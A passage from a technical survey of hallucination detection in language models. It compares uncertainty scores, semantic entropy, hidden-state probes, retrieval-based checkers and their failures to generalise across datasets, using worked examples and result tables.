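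More recent methods aim to improve the detector's reasoning. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that wrong predictions were strongly associated with reasoning that never quoted the source. Training the model to quote a relevant passage at each step improved span detection and added little text. *SOPO* trains a detector that works over several turns and rewards it with the average span F1 across all turns.

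### The first token of a hallucinated span

Most of these detectors need the finished answer. LettuceDetect, CORTEX's smoothing and the reasoning models all use words that come after the token they are evaluating. A detector that interrupts a model while it writes can use only the text so far, and the useful evidence may be concentrated in a single token.

Snel and Oh found the first token of a hallucinated span much easier to detect (AUROC near 0.8) than the later ones (slightly above 0.5). They recovered the probabilities that Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 had assigned at every step of their RAGTruth answers. Each model's answers contain between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans.

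The best signal tested was entropy, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when several tokens are plausible. If a model gives "two" and "four" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. Once it has written "four", it might give "railway" a probability of 0.98 and some other word 0.02, and the entropy drops to 0.10 even though the model is in the middle of an error.

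The first-token result held in all four models but varied a lot between answers. Snel and Oh didn't separate contradictions from unsupported additions, so the pattern might be stronger for one than the other.

The best time to flag an error during generation is therefore at the very start of the span, before the model has written the rest of it. If a detector waits for several suspicious tokens in a row, these signals don't provide them. This may partly explain why the detectors in Itkin's study took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm.

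But the first tokens of hallucinations are too rare for entropy alone to detect them reliably. Itkin's counts imply that about 4 in 1,000 tokens that follow a sound token start a hallucination. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 might, for instance, catch 60% of these starts while wrongly flagging 20% of sound tokens. In 1,000 tokens, it would catch two or three starts and raise about 200 false alarms. A stricter threshold would improve the ratio but miss most of the starts. Snel and Oh suggest, but didn't test, that hidden states might give a stronger signal at the first token.

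### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Contradictions and unsupported additions, the two kinds of unfaithful content, require different checks. To confirm a contradiction, a detector needs to find only one passage that covers the same fact and conflicts with the statement. To confirm an unsupported addition, it has to check the whole source and establish that no passage supports the statement, even through paraphrase or inference. If the software cuts off part of a long source, a supported statement can look like an addition, and the detector may miss a contradiction if the missing part contained the correct value.

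The two kinds of hallucination probably also produce different signals inside the model. When a model adds something that isn't in the source, it has nothing to copy, so low attention to the source and a high parametric knowledge score are plausible warning signs. These signs appear whether or not the addition is true. When a model contradicts the source, it may have attended to the right words, such as "two railway lines", and still written "four". The poor result of Lookback Lens on ContraTales fits this explanation, although those stories are synthetic and the attention came from an observer model.

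CORTEX could have trouble with contradictions for a different reason. A source that gives the number of lines as two might greatly change the hidden state of "four", so the assumption that documents have less influence on hallucinated tokens may not hold. The classifier could still learn to recognise the direction of the change. Furumai and colleagues report one combined score for all hallucinations, so their results don't show how well CORTEX detects contradictions.

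Identifying a hallucination's type is harder than finding its span. The detector from Kovács and colleagues had a span F1 of 69% across all their data, but this fell to 59% when a span counted only if the detector also correctly labelled it as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a fabricated reference.

Subtle contradictions are easy to miss because almost everything around them is right. In an example that Kovács and Recski take from RAGTruth, the source passage describes the third quartile as splitting off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but the answer has "highest 75%". Every word of the error appears in the source, so a detector that looks only for new words or numbers would miss it. To catch the error, a detector has to check which number goes with which word. The answer also wrongly describes the median as the middle value of the lower half, but the annotation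 printed with the example marks only "highest 75%". If annotators overlook such errors, a detector trained on their annotations learns to overlook them too.

Kovács and colleagues found the same pattern in their detector's mistakes on code and tool output. The hardest cases included a wrong field name or condition that uses real names from the project, and a fluent summary with one incorrect version number, count or filename. In the example of the bald character who gets a haircut, the conflicting sentences may not share any important words, and a detector needs to know what a haircut involves to recognize the conflict.

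Subtle additions are hard to detect because they resemble reasonable inferences. A review that praises a bar's "amazing happy hour" supports the claim that the bar has a happy hour, but not that it runs "from 4 pm to 7 pm", even though those are typical hours. A detector that measures similarity in meaning will tend to accept the added hours because they fit the topic of the source, while one that requires explicit support for every word will also flag harmless paraphrases. How strict the detector should be depends on how much inference the annotators allowed.

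## How can a detector judge an answer without a source?

If a user asks a chatbot when the lithographer Lillian Richter was born and supplies no document, a source-checking detector has nothing to compare the reply with. Detectors for closed-book answers therefore use one of three substitutes. Some measure the model's uncertainty, assuming that its probability is spread over more alternatives when it makes something up. Others use a probe trained on the model's hidden states, which may differ between facts it has learned and facts it has not. The rest search for evidence after the model has answered.

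### Token probability and entropy

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the cheapest uncertainty score is that probability. Researchers usually report it as −log p, which is high when the model considered its own token unlikely. Suppose a model has written "Lillian Richter was born in" and gives the next word these (invented) probabilities:

| Next word | Chicago | 1932 | 1915 | Anything else |
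|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model then draws "1932", but Richter was born in 1915. The word's probability is 0.30, so a detector that flags words below 0.5 catches the error.

Entropy is calculated from all the probabilities in the row. Here it is about 1.17, if "anything else" is treated as a single word, and it would be the same if the model had drawn the correct year. Entropy can therefore show that the model might go wrong at this point, but not whether it did.

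Both scores also have a problem that isn't obvious from this example. "1932" has a low probability mainly because the model might have named a birthplace instead of a year. That possibility is irrelevant to whether the year is right, and it would have made "1915" look even more suspicious.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, try to remove the irrelevant uncertainty. A model can be unsure which claim to make next (a year or a place), how to word it ("art" or "painting"), or what the fact is (1932 or 1915). Only uncertainty about the fact matters for fact-checking. Their score, claim-conditioned probability, works as follows:

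1. Take the ten most probable alternatives for a word, including the word itself.
2. Put each alternative in the word's place and use an entailment model to compare the result with the original text.
3. If the new text entails the original, count the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as a different answer to the same question. If it does neither, ignore it, because it begins a different claim.
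4. Divide the probability of the same-meaning alternatives by the probability of the same-meaning and contradicting alternatives together.

The alternative "1915" (probability 0.10) contradicts "1932" (0.30), so it counts in the denominator. "Chicago" (0.50) begins a different claim, so the score excludes it. The score for "1932" is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, compared with a raw probability of 0.30. If the 0.50 had belonged to another way of writing the year 1932, it would have counted in both the numerator and the denominator, and the score would be 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89.

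The higher score is a better estimate of the model's confidence in the year, but the year is wrong, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now misses the error. Claim-conditioned probability measures uncertainty about the claim rather than its wording, so it helps detect errors only when the model is uncertain about the claim.

Fadeeva and colleagues score a claim by multiplying the scores of its words and subtracting the product from 1. They give function words such as "in" a score of 1, so these words don't affect the product. When they highlight text, they leave a word unmarked if it belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, which avoids some of the over-flagging by claim checkers.

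On English biographies written by four models and labelled automatically using Wikipedia, claim-conditioned probability had a claim-level AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the best other uncertainty score on each model. On 100 claims labelled by people, it reached 0.78, while FActScore, which looks claims up in Wikipedia, reached 0.72. This is surprising for a method with no access to evidence, but the sample is small, and FActScore gives only yes-or-no verdicts, which tends to lower its AUROC.

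The entailment checks added 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller entailment model. That excludes the time GPT-4 took to split the biographies into claims.

### Why token probabilities flag too much

The claim scores don't show how well these methods pick out the words at fault. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity dataset to measure this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units that they call entities, though these include function words as well as names and dates. GPT-4o converted existing claim labels into entity labels, which the researchers then checked and corrected. About 15% of the entities are hallucinated.

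They had Llama-3-8B compute five uncertainty scores for each token and averaged them over each entity. Precision and recall in this table are for the threshold that gives the best F1:

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
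| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Claim-conditioned probability had a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, the same as a detector that flagged every entity would have. Token probability and entropy were barely more selective.

Uncertainty is a poor signal of hallucination partly because of where it occurs in a sentence. Llama was least confident at the beginning, where many continuations are possible, and grew more confident as the sentence went on. Yet hallucinations became more common, rising from 9% of the first six words to 36% of the last six. This fits Snel and Oh's finding that the later tokens of a hallucinated span are harder to detect.

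SAR and Focus both adjust for context. SAR gives a token less weight if deleting it hardly changes the meaning of the sentence. It misses many hallucinated names because deleting either word alone from a name such as "Santa Cruz" makes little difference. Focus scores only keywords, corrects for how rare each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to the later ones that attend to them. It was the best of the five methods with all 17 models tested, but it still gave high uncertainty to correct names and titles, such as "American" and "A Bronx Tale". Using a larger model usually made almost no difference.

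These results probably understate how well uncertainty detects hallucinations. Llama was scoring ChatGPT's text, so the numbers reflect how improbable the text was under Llama, not ChatGPT's uncertainty when generating it. Fadeeva and colleagues had already criticised this kind of set-up as biased. When Obeso and colleagues computed entropy for Llama-3.1-8B on its own long answers, AUROC over entities was 0.74, which is still far from dependable. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the entities in Obeso and colleagues' test were mostly names, dates and citations.

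### Semantic entropy

A model can also reveal uncertainty by giving different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where c runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of each. Suppose a model answers the question about Richter's birth ten times. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1915 and one means 1940. Estimating p(c) from these counts gives a semantic entropy of 0.90. If all ten answers had different wording, ordinary entropy over the wordings would be 2.30, and most of that would reflect only the choice of words.

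The 0.90 applies to the question as a whole, which is enough when the answer contains only one fact. But if the model writes a biography ten times, the versions will differ in content and order, and a word in one may have no counterpart in the others. Yeh and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their comparison for this reason. A developer could ask a separate set of questions about each claim, but each set would require several more samples.

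*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes the difficulty as choosing what scale to measure uncertainty at. The distribution over whole answers is often too coarse for judging correctness, while a single token is too small to carry meaning. Claim-level scores such as claim-conditioned probability are a compromise between the two.

### A probe trained on web-search labels

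Obeso and colleagues used web search to label a large set of answers, then trained a probe to predict those labels from hidden states. After training, the probe doesn't need search or repeated sampling.

Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and added ten times as many of their own, covering general topics, biographies, citations and court cases. The prompts called for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent something. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

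The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with errors inserted, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. This noise limits how good the probe can be and also affects its measured results.

Because harmless tokens inherit their entity's label, the training loss combines a penalty for each token with a penalty for each span:

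loss = (1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum is over tokens and the second is over labelled spans, with max pᵢ being the highest token score in the span. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for all others, because entities make up a small part of the text.

If the probe scores the four tokens of the hallucinated span "born in 2002" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, with the high score on the final "02", the token penalties add up to 6.32 before weighting, mostly because the probe failed to flag "born" and "in". The span penalty is only 0.11, because one token scored high. If the span were correct, that same high score would make the span penalty 2.30. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later focuses on the highest-scoring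 token in each span.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the language model. Unlike a linear probe, these adapters can change what the model writes. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions largely prevented this and reduced accuracy only slightly.

The next table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. In the first three rows, AUROC is computed over entities, each given the score of its highest-scoring token. For MATH, a set of maths problems, it is computed over whole solutions.

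| Test set | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is greatest on long answers. Uncertainty can work just as well on short ones, because when an answer contains only one fact, most of the uncertainty is about that fact. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy reached 0.94 on TriviaQA, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92.

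The results on MATH are more surprising, since the training data contained no maths. They suggest that the probe detects something broader than invented names. Even so, the best probe for the 70-billion-parameter model caught only 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the non-hallucinated ones.

Short answers are easier to label, but probes trained only on short answers from TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short answers.

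### Using a probe on another model's text

A probe is more useful if it can also check text from a model whose hidden states are unavailable. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for five models and ran each model, with its probe, on answers generated by the others. AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked its own model's text.

Every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, probably because a larger model's text can include obscure facts that a smaller model never learned and can't distinguish from inventions. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to save money by using a small model to monitor a stronger one.

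Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, report a seemingly opposite result. They trained a small neural network on one model's hidden states and applied it directly to another's. Across five pairs of models, AUROC over whole answers was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

In the experiment by Obeso and colleagues, the monitoring model reads another model's answer as text and computes its own hidden states, so the probe always receives the kind of input it was trained on. Deng and colleagues instead gave the detector the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. The same position in two models' hidden states can represent unrelated things, so the weights the detector learned on one model become meaningless on another.

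Deng and colleagues got better results from the relations between hidden states, such as the distance between two tokens' hidden states. A simple version scored 0.62 to 0.67, about the same as a score based on token probabilities and below semantic entropy, which scored about 0.75. Their full method adds relations between layers and between parts of each hidden state, and trains on several models while holding one out as practice for an unfamiliar model. For most users, having the monitor reread the text is simpler, though it requires an extra pass through a second model.

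### Later probes

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network trained on the same LongFact labels. They report an AUROC of 0.95 on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. But each probe's AUROC matches its accuracy to four decimal places, which is very unlikely unless one column was copied from the other. At a 10% false-positive rate, recall was 0.70 for the neural network and 0.69 for the linear probe, so the gain may be small.

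Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, looked for signals in the mixture-of-experts layers that many recent open models use. Each of these layers contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Gemma-4-26B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that it always uses. Their detector, InnerExpert, measures how evenly the router spreads its probability over the experts, how much the chosen experts' outputs differ, and which experts the model has used so far. It combines these with standard measures of hidden states and attention.

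Its training data came from 2024 and 2025 news questions. The model answered each question with and without reference evidence, and another language model marked the hallucinated words.

The detector's average AUROC over tokens was 0.75 on Gemma and 0.76 on the smaller OLMoE, compared with 0.54 and 0.64 for entropy. Over whole answers, its best versions reached 0.91 and 0.88. The benefit came from combining signals, because individual ones were unreliable. The router's uncertainty alone scored 0.45 over tokens on Gemma and 0.57 on OLMoE.

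The token figures can't be compared with the 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues report for entities, because InnerExpert's scores don't count finding just one token in a span as a success. Fonseca and colleagues also didn't test a linear probe on the full hidden states, so it is unclear whether the expert signals add anything to what an ordinary probe would find. Generating text with InnerExpert takes about three times as long as normal, though most methods that sample several answers take even longer.

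### Searching for evidence afterwards

Some detectors search for a source after the answer is written. FActScore and a similar system called SAFE split an answer into claims, retrieve evidence for each one, and use a language model to check whether the evidence supports the claim. FActScore uses Wikipedia, while other systems search the web.

This changes the question from whether a claim is true to whether a source supports it. If a search finds the Wikipedia passage on Richter, any detector from the previous section can compare "1932" with it and find the contradiction. But the detector still checks only whether the claim agrees with the retrieved passage. The search may return a page about a different Lillian Richter, an outdated page or nothing, and the detector then has to treat the claim as undetermined or apply one of the rules for insufficient evidence. On 100 biography claims that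 Fadeeva and colleagues had labelled by hand, FActScore agreed with the labels 77.2% of the time.

Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each requiring several searches and calls to a language model. If each sentence contains ten claims and each claim needs three searches, a twenty-sentence answer requires 600 searches. The system also has to wait for a complete sentence before it can extract claims, so it cannot stop the model in the middle of a false name.

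The claims are paraphrases, so they have to be matched to words in the original text to produce token labels. Fadeeva and colleagues could not match about 5% of the claims in biographies written by one of the models they tested. This is one reason Obeso and colleagues labelled entities in place instead of extracting claims.

### Detecting errors in reasoning

A detector that can do arithmetic can check a new calculation for mistakes using only the problem and the solution. A search engine is little help for this.

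Min and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to detect such errors. These detectors, called TokenHD, are separate from the model that wrote the solution. They score every token in one pass, without writing out any reasoning.

The training labels came from four other language models, which marked the faulty passages in maths solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Min and colleagues gave more weight to the labellers that agreed best with GPT-5 and o3 on a small validation set. The weighted labels had a token-level F1 of 78.2% against the labels from GPT-5 and o3, compared with 60.2% for a plain average. During training, the researchers also gave more weight to hallucinated tokens, which are rare.

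The next table gives results on Math-500, a set of competition-style problems. F1 covers only solutions that contain errors. The last column is the share of tokens left unflagged in correct solutions.

| Detector | Token-level F1 | Unflagged in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 9.9% | 98.9% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6% | 94.8% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6% | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 55.1% | 99.8% |
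| o4-mini, prompted | 71.4% | 99.9% |

On these problems, the larger detector's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so the scores measure agreement with those models. Human raters, however, gave the labels 4.63 out of 5 for quality.

The skill doesn't transfer equally well to all text. On maths solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter detector's F1 fell to 41.4%, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised it only to 42.5%. On programming problems from Code-Elo, F1 was 49.4% but rose to 73.6% after training on a mixture that included code. More varied training data can therefore close some of these gaps, but apparently not all.

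### When the model is confidently wrong

The main objection to uncertainty scores is that they can be low even when the answer is false. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two ways this can happen. If the training data are wrong or incomplete, the model may put most of its probability on an incorrect answer. Each token can also be likely given the tokens before it, even though the whole claim is false.

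Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured a particularly awkward case, where a model is confidently wrong about something it knows. They asked three open models trivia questions and kept those that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then changed the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to be truthful. About 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

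Simhi and colleagues measured certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions the models knew the answer to still fell on the confident side of the threshold. These percentages don't apply to errors in general, because the experiment excluded questions the models couldn't answer. The answers were also only a few tokens long, and the experiment judged each one as a whole.

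Larger and instruction-tuned models also made confident errors. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. Mistral became more confident in its errors after instruction tuning. About 20% of them had a certainty of at least 0.5 before the tuning, and about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9 after it.

Correct answers were still more certain on average, so uncertainty scores remain useful for ranking. But this helps little in medicine or law, where people may take confidence as a reason not to check.

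Probes are a better way to judge confident answers without a source. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of making models withhold wrong answers and found that methods based on certainty did well on errors overall but much worse on confident ones. Linear probes did only slightly worse on confident errors, and adding more of these errors to a probe's training data improved its results on them further.

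A plausible reason is that the correct answer is still available inside the model. When Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations to favour truthful answers, they corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions whose answers the models knew, compared with 5% to 7% on questions whose answers they didn't know. A probe might detect the same knowledge.

This reply doesn't cover falsehoods that the model learned from its training data. A well-learned myth may look much like a well-learned fact in the hidden states, and HACK didn't test such cases. InnerExpert's main test also excludes them, since it uses questions about events after the model's training, and most errors on those questions are inventions. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that detectors based on sampling or internal signals treat repeated falsehoods as low-uncertainty "by design".

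Outside evidence can expose a falsehood the model has learned, because search results don't depend on the model. Fadeeva and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Varshney and colleagues that avoids many searches by looking up only the claims the model is unsure about. However, this approach would never check a myth that the model states with high confidence.

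## Does a detector built for one kind work on the other?

It is hard to test whether a detector built for RAG answers also works on closed-book answers, because a model can often answer a question either from the source or from parametric knowledge, and the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

### Facts too recent to remember

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) avoided this problem by asking only about facts that the models could not have learned, so a correct answer could come only from the source. They collected Wikipedia statements whose cited references date from after 23 May 2024, too late for the training data of the four models they used (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Mistral-7B).

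Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the facts into questions. Some prompts contain the passage with the answer among similar but irrelevant passages. Others contain only irrelevant passages, so the model should decline to answer. The four models wrote 18,492 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the words that the passages don't support. The dataset, RAGognize, labels text as unfaithful to the passages, whether or not it is true. One annotator checked 100 of the labels, but only at the level of whole answers, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 was 95.4%.

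RAGognizer, the detector, is a probe, in this case a small neural network, attached to the middle layer of a language model. An ordinary probe leaves the language model unchanged, but Ridder and colleagues trained the two together, using LoRA adapters in the language model and a combined loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × detection loss, with λ = 1

The detection loss is binary cross-entropy over the answer's tokens. Its gradient also adjusts the adapters below the detector, which pushes the hidden states of hallucinated and sound tokens further apart. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the AUROC achievable at the middle layer from 0.79 to 0.90. It also reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 57% to 13%, partly because the model declined to answer more often. When the source contained the answer, the share still fell from 43% to 16%.

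Ridder and colleagues then compared token-level AUROC on three datasets. An asterisk means the detector was trained on different examples from that dataset.

| Detector | RAGTruth (questions) | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.96* | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| HDM-2 | 0.91* | 0.69 | 0.75* |
| Lookback Lens | 0.85* | 0.78* | – |
| Probe from Obeso and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
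| RAGognizer (Qwen3-4B) | 0.90 | 0.93* | 0.77 |

All three datasets supply a source, so the kind of hallucination stays the same even as LettuceDetect's score falls from 0.96 to 0.61. RAGognizer's score falls by only 0.03 on RAGTruth but by 0.16 on HDM-Bench.

The probe from Obeso and colleagues is the only detector in the table trained on closed-book answers. Its training rewarded it for one high-scoring token per span, so this AUROC, which counts every token, puts it at a disadvantage, and its scores look mediocre. When Ridder and colleagues scored each answer by its highest token score, the probe averaged 0.83 over four datasets, second only to RAGognizer's 0.86.

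In one of those four results, the probe scored 0.83 on RAGognize even though its model could not have known the facts, so it must have picked up something other than a mismatch with parametric knowledge. It may have found a signal common to both kinds of hallucination, or it may just have given low scores to refusals, which contain no invented names or dates.

### Removing the source

For a more direct comparison, Ridder and colleagues used ConflictQA, a set of questions about popular subjects that models have probably learned about. In one condition, the source contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In another, the two agree, and in the last there is no source. These are AUROCs over whole answers:

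| Detector | Source contradicts parametric knowledge | Source agrees | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 0.954 | 0.981 | 0.685 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.309 |
| HDM-2 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.589 |
| RAGognizer | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.693 |
| Probe from Obeso and colleagues | 0.851 | 0.974 | 0.723 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.618 |
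| Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.656 | 0.616 |

Every detector in the table does worse without a source, including the three in the bottom rows, which don't need one. The probe, which Obeso and colleagues designed for closed-book answers, drops from 0.97 to 0.72. The closed-book condition must therefore be harder for some reason other than using the wrong type of detector, so the missing source may not fully explain why the source-checking detectors do worse.

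The detectors' ranking is better evidence of a mismatch. MiniCheck scores 0.10 higher than the probe when the source contradicts parametric knowledge and 0.04 lower when there is no source. The reversal is in the expected direction, though the second difference is small. HDM-2 is supposed to check both the source and common knowledge, but it scores only 0.59 without a source.

Ridder and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the answers in each condition. If the model repeats a false source, its answer is faithful but non-factual, so the correct label depends on whether the labels are based on the source or on the facts. The high scores of MiniCheck and LettuceDetect suggest that the labels are based on the source when there is one. Without a source, they can presumably only be based on the facts. If so, the last column measures detection of a different kind of hallucination from the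 other two.

A detector with no useful information should score about 0.5, but LettuceDetect scored 0.309 because it gave correct answers *higher* hallucination scores than wrong ones in 69% of pairs. Reversing its scores would make it as good as RAGognizer on this test. It is unclear why LettuceDetect favoured wrong answers. Every specific detail may look unsupported when there is no source, and the correct answers may have contained more details. Or the correct answers may have been longer, since taking the maximum token score penalises longer answers. In either case, a source-checking detector can do worse than chance without a source, and a developer who used one on closed-book answers would tend to flag correct answers over wrong ones.

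### Uncertainty estimators on both kinds

Uncertainty estimators don't need a source, so in principle they could work on either kind of answer. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 of them on RAGTruth and on three closed-book tasks from HalluLens: short questions, long answers, and questions about things that don't exist. They used Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, because RAGTruth has human labels for answers from these models. All their results are for whole answers.

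Most estimators had moderate to strong AUROCs on the short closed-book questions, but many were close to chance on RAGTruth. The ranking of the estimators also changed from task to task. Agnimo and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if every pair is reversed. With the model held fixed, the average tau between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13. This means that an estimator that beats another on one task has only about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task.

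The four tasks make six pairs, and three of those pairs compare one closed-book task with another. The kind of hallucination, in the HalluLens sense, therefore stays the same in half the comparisons, so the low average alone does not show that the two kinds need different estimators. Changing the model also changed the ranking. With the task held fixed, tau was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short questions, but only 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for nonexistent things.

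On RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-13B, token count predicted hallucination better than any of the 46 estimators. It gave an AUROC of 0.75, while the best estimator, which uses attention weights, reached 0.69. Of the shortest fifth of the answers, 27% contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Long answers offer more opportunities for error, and length may also indicate the task, since RAGTruth's data-to-text answers are the longest and the most likely to contain hallucinations.

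When Agnimo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the token count was nearly useless, as expected (0.54 to 0.57 on average). Token probability and claim-conditioned probability were still somewhat useful on Mistral's answers (0.64 to 0.75 in each length group), but fell to around chance or below on both Llama models. So whether these two estimators measure anything besides length depends on the model.

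Hajji and colleagues argue more strongly that the kind of hallucination matters. They tested six open models on closed-book questions from HalluLens and on three sets of questions with flawed passages. The passage lacks the answer in one set, contradicts the facts in another, and contradicts itself in the third. Semantic entropy was the best method on the closed-book questions but did poorly on the questions with passages. Their explanation is that a model with no knowledge of a fact invents a different answer each time, while a model with a bad passage repeats the same wrong answer, so its samples agree.

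Their preferred method for answers with a source adapts an existing algorithm called RAUQ. It computes a running confidence for each token:

cₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) aₜ cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability of the token, aₜ is an attention weight, and α sets the balance between the token's probability and the confidence carried over from earlier tokens. If α is 0.5, pₜ is 0.8 and the previous confidence is 0.9, an attention weight of 0.6 gives a new confidence of 0.67, while 0.1 gives 0.45. In the original algorithm, aₜ is the attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues replaced it with the average attention to the prompt, for the same reason that Lookback Lens measures attention to the source.

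Hajji and colleagues give detailed scores for Qwen-2.5-7B on the self-contradicting passages. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469, the version of RAUQ that uses attention to the prompt had 0.722, and the original RAUQ, which uses attention to the previous token, had 0.709. Attention to the prompt therefore accounts for very little of the advantage over semantic entropy. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to maximise AUROC on the benchmarks they then reported, which favours both versions of RAUQ over methods with nothing to tune.

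The ConflictQA results don't fit their explanation well either. There, semantic entropy did slightly better with a contradicting source (0.70) than with none (0.62), though Ridder and colleagues used only 100 prompts per condition for methods that need repeated sampling. In the experiments by Hajji and colleagues, the questions, passages and answer formats all differ between the two kinds, so semantic entropy may do poorly on those datasets for other reasons.

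### Failures without a change of kind

Detectors often fail on a new dataset even when both datasets supply a source. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) began with ReDeEP, the method that separates the source's influence from that of parametric knowledge. Its AUROC over whole answers is 0.73 on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, but when they recomputed it for each task, it was 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text.

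The combined figure can be higher than the figure for any single task because the tasks have different hallucination rates. In this data, 86% of the data-to-text answers contain a hallucination, compared with about half of the other answers. A detector can therefore raise its combined figure a lot by giving every data-to-text answer a high score, whatever it contains. Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and passes all others, and its AUROC is 0.71.

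A detector based on hidden states could easily learn the same rule. Data-to-text prompts contain structured records, and a linear probe on Llama's hidden states distinguished them from other prompts perfectly. Much of ReDeEP's apparent success on RAGTruth may therefore come from recognizing the task rather than detecting hallucinations. The same could be true of other detectors evaluated with a single score for all of RAGTruth.

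Dubanowska and colleagues next trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. The AUROC of a logistic regression on hidden states fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and that of ReDeEP fell from 0.73 to 0.52. Training on one RAGTruth task and testing on another gave AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.65. But the same detectors reached only 0.50 to 0.71 on the tasks they had trained on, so some of them were close to chance even without a change of task.

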